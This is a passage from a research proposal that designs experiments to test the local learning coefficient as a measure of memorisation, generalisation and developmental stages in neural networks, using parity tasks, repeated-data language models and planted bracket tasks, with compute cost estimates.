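Sparse parity avoids the problem. Each input is a string of 40 random bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones among three secret positions is odd. There are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, so among the 51 million examples in a run of 100,000 steps, only about a thousand would repeat by chance. Other runs would draw the same number of examples from fixed pools of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000.

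Flipping 10 per cent of the labels at random would make the test more informative. A network that has learned the rule then has a population loss of at least 0.325, while one that gives both labels equal probability has a loss of 0.693. Training loss on a fixed pool can fall below 0.325 only if the network memorises flipped labels. Flipping labels also keeps the best solution's weights finite, whereas without it the weights could keep growing to make the predictions more confident.

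The experimenter would estimate the LLC on the same million fresh examples for every network, and also on the training pool for the repeated runs. They would mainly compare networks with the same population loss, for example 0.5 or 0.4. This is possible only once the repeated networks have begun to generalise. Before that, a network that has memorised its pool makes confident mistakes on new inputs, so its population loss is probably above 0.693, and the fresh runs have no natural counterpart at that loss.

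Half the runs of each kind would end with the learning rate falling to zero, to separate the effect of repetition from that of distance to a minimum. Another set would train on a fixed pool with entirely random labels, which a network can only memorise. If their LLC also falls late in training, the fall does not indicate generalisation. Gu and colleagues trained 24 networks that could serve as the same control for addition. These networks fitted tables without the addition rule, but their accuracy on withheld entries stayed below 0.0014.

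If λ depends only on the solution that training reaches, networks trained on fresh and repeated data should have similar λ estimates when they use the same mechanism and have the same loss, especially after the learning rate has fallen to zero. Only the repeated-data runs should show an earlier peak, when they memorise. If a gap remained after generalisation, it would mean that repetition leaves a lasting difference in the weights, such as stored answers alongside the rule. Even the LLC of a fully trained toy model would then be a poor guide to a single-epoch model.

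### One language model on less and less text

The second test would repeat this comparison on ordinary text. An experimenter would train 100-million-parameter models for 10 billion tokens each, using the full dataset, a quarter, a sixteenth or a sixty-fourth of it. Each smaller dataset would be a subset of the larger ones. All runs would have the same number of steps and the same learning-rate schedule, and the data would be reshuffled before each pass.

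Existing formulas give rough estimates of the expected losses. The fourth column below shows estimates from the formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted, in which text gradually loses value as it is repeated. The last column shows estimates from Chai and Xiong's formula.

| Share of the text | Passes | Distinct tokens | Worth in fresh tokens | Extra loss in bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
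| All | 1 | 10 billion | 10 billion | 0 |
| One quarter | 4 | 2.5 billion | 9.3 billion | 0.002 |
| One sixteenth | 16 | 625 million | 6.6 billion | 0.05 |
| One sixty-fourth | 64 | 156 million | 2.5 billion | about 1 |

The run in the last row uses more than the 16 passes that Chai and Xiong tested, and it would probably fail as the 44-pass runs did. It is still useful because it should involve the most memorisation. Its early checkpoints could be compared with those of other runs at the same held-out loss.

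Such matching matters because a difference in loss can be mistaken for a difference in λ. At four bytes per token, the extra loss in the third row is about 0.14 per token. If the sampled models have equally high loss in both runs, as sometimes happened with Pythia, the LLC estimates will differ by about 4 at an inverse temperature of 30. In Hoogland and colleagues' small language model, the estimate fell by only 1.57 in the stage before induction.

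At each checkpoint, the experimenter would estimate the LLC on training text and on held-out text. The two estimates should be nearly equal in the single-pass run. In the repeated runs, small changes to the weights should raise the loss on memorised passages more than the loss on new text. An LLC estimate based on the divergence from the model's own predictions would show whether the gap comes from memorisation or from the remaining slope on held-out text. An extra run with the same amount of repetition but clustered repeats would show how much their spacing matters.

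If repetition explains why toy models and language models behave differently, the four LLC curves should differ even at equal held-out loss. If size and distance from a minimum explain it, the curves for one and four passes should be almost the same. The order of the stages should also stay the same at 16 passes. The LLC is unlikely to fall after memorisation in any of the runs, because a language model can rarely replace the details of a passage with a rule.

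### Moving checkpoints closer to a minimum

The third test, of the measurement claim, makes several copies of each checkpoint from a single-pass run and continues training them in different ways. In one copy, the learning rate falls to zero on fresh text. In another, the learning rate stays the same but the batch size increases eightfold, the change that Vyas and colleagues made. A third continues unchanged. Comparing the copies shows whether the LLC changed because the noise fell or because the model kept learning.

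In the one-parameter valley from earlier, an eightfold increase in batch size reduces the average height above the floor by a factor of eight. However, larger batches and lower learning rates both do little in directions where the loss is still falling slowly, so they bring a checkpoint closer to a minimum without reaching one. A fourth copy would therefore train on a small fixed sample until its loss stopped falling. This would bring it near a minimum of the loss on that sample, but would require repeating data.

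The aim is to test whether checkpoints with higher estimates still have higher estimates afterwards. Estimates generally rise during training, so the comparison should be between neighbouring checkpoints, or between models with different seeds at the same step, to keep that rise from determining the result.

Supporters of the measurement claim would predict that the estimates shift by similar amounts and keep their order. If differences between checkpoints mostly reflect remaining slopes, many should shrink or change sign. The dip before induction in the small language model is a good test case. It should remain when the learning rate falls if it reflects a simpler model, but shrink if it comes from a remaining slope. Copies that form induction heads during the extra training would need separate analysis.

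### A known task inside a pretraining corpus

The fourth test would make the marker claim easier to check in a realistic model. Ji and colleagues had to identify their bracket circuit by hand. An experimenter could instead add to the pretraining text a task whose solution is known, and choose when that task first appears in training.

The task could use four types of bracket that appear nowhere else in the corpus. Each example would give a series of opening brackets, some already closed, and ask for the brackets needed to close the rest in the right order. An opening bracket would never be a correct answer, which would remove the ambiguity that lowered Pythia's accuracy. There are also enough examples to avoid repetition, with about 7 × 10^21 complete strings of 40 brackets alone.

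The new task would make up 1 per cent of the tokens and enter at a random step in each run. The training step would then not predict when a model learns the task, so an LLC estimate that merely rises with training could not pass the test. One group of models would see fresh examples, and another would see a small repeated set. The repeated set also guards against the models failing to learn the task, because some transformers in Charton and Kempe's experiments learned only with repetition. A third group would see the same strings with shuffled answers, and a fourth would see no new task.

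After training, the experimenter would disable the components that track the brackets to find out when each became important. If the marker claim is right, their LLC, measured on the new task, should change around that time, but not when the answers are shuffled. A sceptic would expect the task loss and the Fisher trace to reveal the change just as early and clearly. If the LLC changes only in the group with repeated examples, the marker found in toy models depends on memorisation.

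The task in this test takes up a steady share of the corpus and has one clean solution, so it may be much easier to detect than an ability that develops from ordinary text. A positive result would show that the marker can work in a large model, while a negative result would count strongly against it.

### Two solutions with the same loss

The fifth test concerns the preference claim. In the bracket experiment from *Patterning*, changing the data altered both the LLC and how easily a network could learn each solution. A better test would vary the two separately.

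Each input could consist of two blocks of 40 bits. The parity of three secret bits in the first block gives the label, and so does the parity of four secret bits in the second. After 10 per cent of the labels are flipped, both rules have the same minimum loss, and combining them doesn't lower it. To find out which rule a network learned, the experimenter would test it on inputs where the two rules disagree.

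The four-bit rule probably has the higher λ because it takes more structure to compute, but this needs checking, for example by training networks on data in which only one block is informative and measuring λ after they converge. The three-bit rule is probably also easier to learn, so a preference for it would prove little. Multiplying all the bits in the second block by a constant greater than one can correct this, because larger inputs produce larger gradients, which should speed up learning of the four-bit rule. This scaling does not change the exact λ, because the network can cancel the constant by dividing the corresponding weights by it. However, the experimenter should undo the scaling before sampling because it can change the LLC estimate.

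With the right constant, a network trained on either block alone would take equally long to learn that block's rule. Any remaining preference for the three-bit rule would then be harder to attribute to speed. With a larger constant, networks would learn the higher-λ rule faster, so explanations based on speed and on λ would make opposite predictions.

As with the brackets, a literal Bayesian account predicts that nearly every network learns the simpler rule. A weaker preference claim predicts only that more than half of the networks learn it when the speeds are equal. If the preference claim is wrong, the result should depend on speed and on the initial weights. With 200 seeds, a share near one half has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a 60–40 split would be detectable.

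The experimenter would run the test with fresh examples and with a repeated pool, each at two batch sizes. If gradient noise biases training toward a low λ, smaller batches should strengthen that bias. Results from Vyas and colleagues suggest this might happen with repeated examples but not in a single pass.

A variant would start with a network that contains both solutions, each contributing half of the output, so the result would not depend on which rule is learned faster. This network has the same loss as either solution alone but probably a higher λ, since more of its weights have to keep particular values. If noisy training favours a lower λ, one half should gradually fade, more often the four-bit half.

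### What the tests would cost

The estimates below cover only training. They use Muennighoff and colleagues' approximation of six operations per parameter per token, and assume a graphics processor (GPU) that sustains 2 × 10^14 operations per second on language models or 1,000 training steps per second on small networks.

| Test | Training runs | GPU-hours | Could it use public checkpoints? |
|---|---|---|---|
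| Fresh and repeated parity | 500 networks | About 14 | No |
| Shares of a text corpus | 40 models with 100 million parameters | About 330 | For a pilot |
| Moving checkpoints toward a minimum | 144 continuations of Pythia-160M, 1 billion tokens each | About 190 | Yes |
| Planted bracket task | 40 models with 100 million parameters | About 330 | Yes, by continuing their training |
| Two solutions with equal loss | 1,600 networks | About 44 | No |

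Estimating the LLC takes additional compute. For the text corpus, one might use 20 checkpoints, two kinds of text and four chains of 500 steps, with 64 contexts of 1,024 tokens per step. This would process about 5 billion tokens per model, half as many as training. For the parity networks, sampling could easily take ten times as much compute as training, but it would still take less than a week on one GPU.

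Muennighoff and colleagues released the models from their 400 training runs, so researchers could compare the local learning coefficient (LLC) after different amounts of repetition without training new models. Pythia's standard and deduplicated versions offer a weaker comparison, because they differ by only half a pass through the training data and were trained on different text.

The test that moves checkpoints toward a minimum could use Pythia and OLMo-2-7B, which provide checkpoints throughout pretraining. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) adds checkpoints from controlled runs of a 31-million-parameter model, so researchers could try out the procedure with little compute. Wang and Du used Pico-LM's gradients from 125 training steps in four model sizes. These gradients would help with the error from a remaining slope, because they could provide a rough estimate of how steep the loss still was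 at each step.

The planted-task experiment could also start from a public checkpoint. Forty continuations of Pythia-160M, each for a billion tokens, would take about 53 GPU-hours instead of 330. The model would then learn the task later in training than it otherwise might, and the restart itself could disturb the LLC. The group without the new task would show how large that disturbance is.
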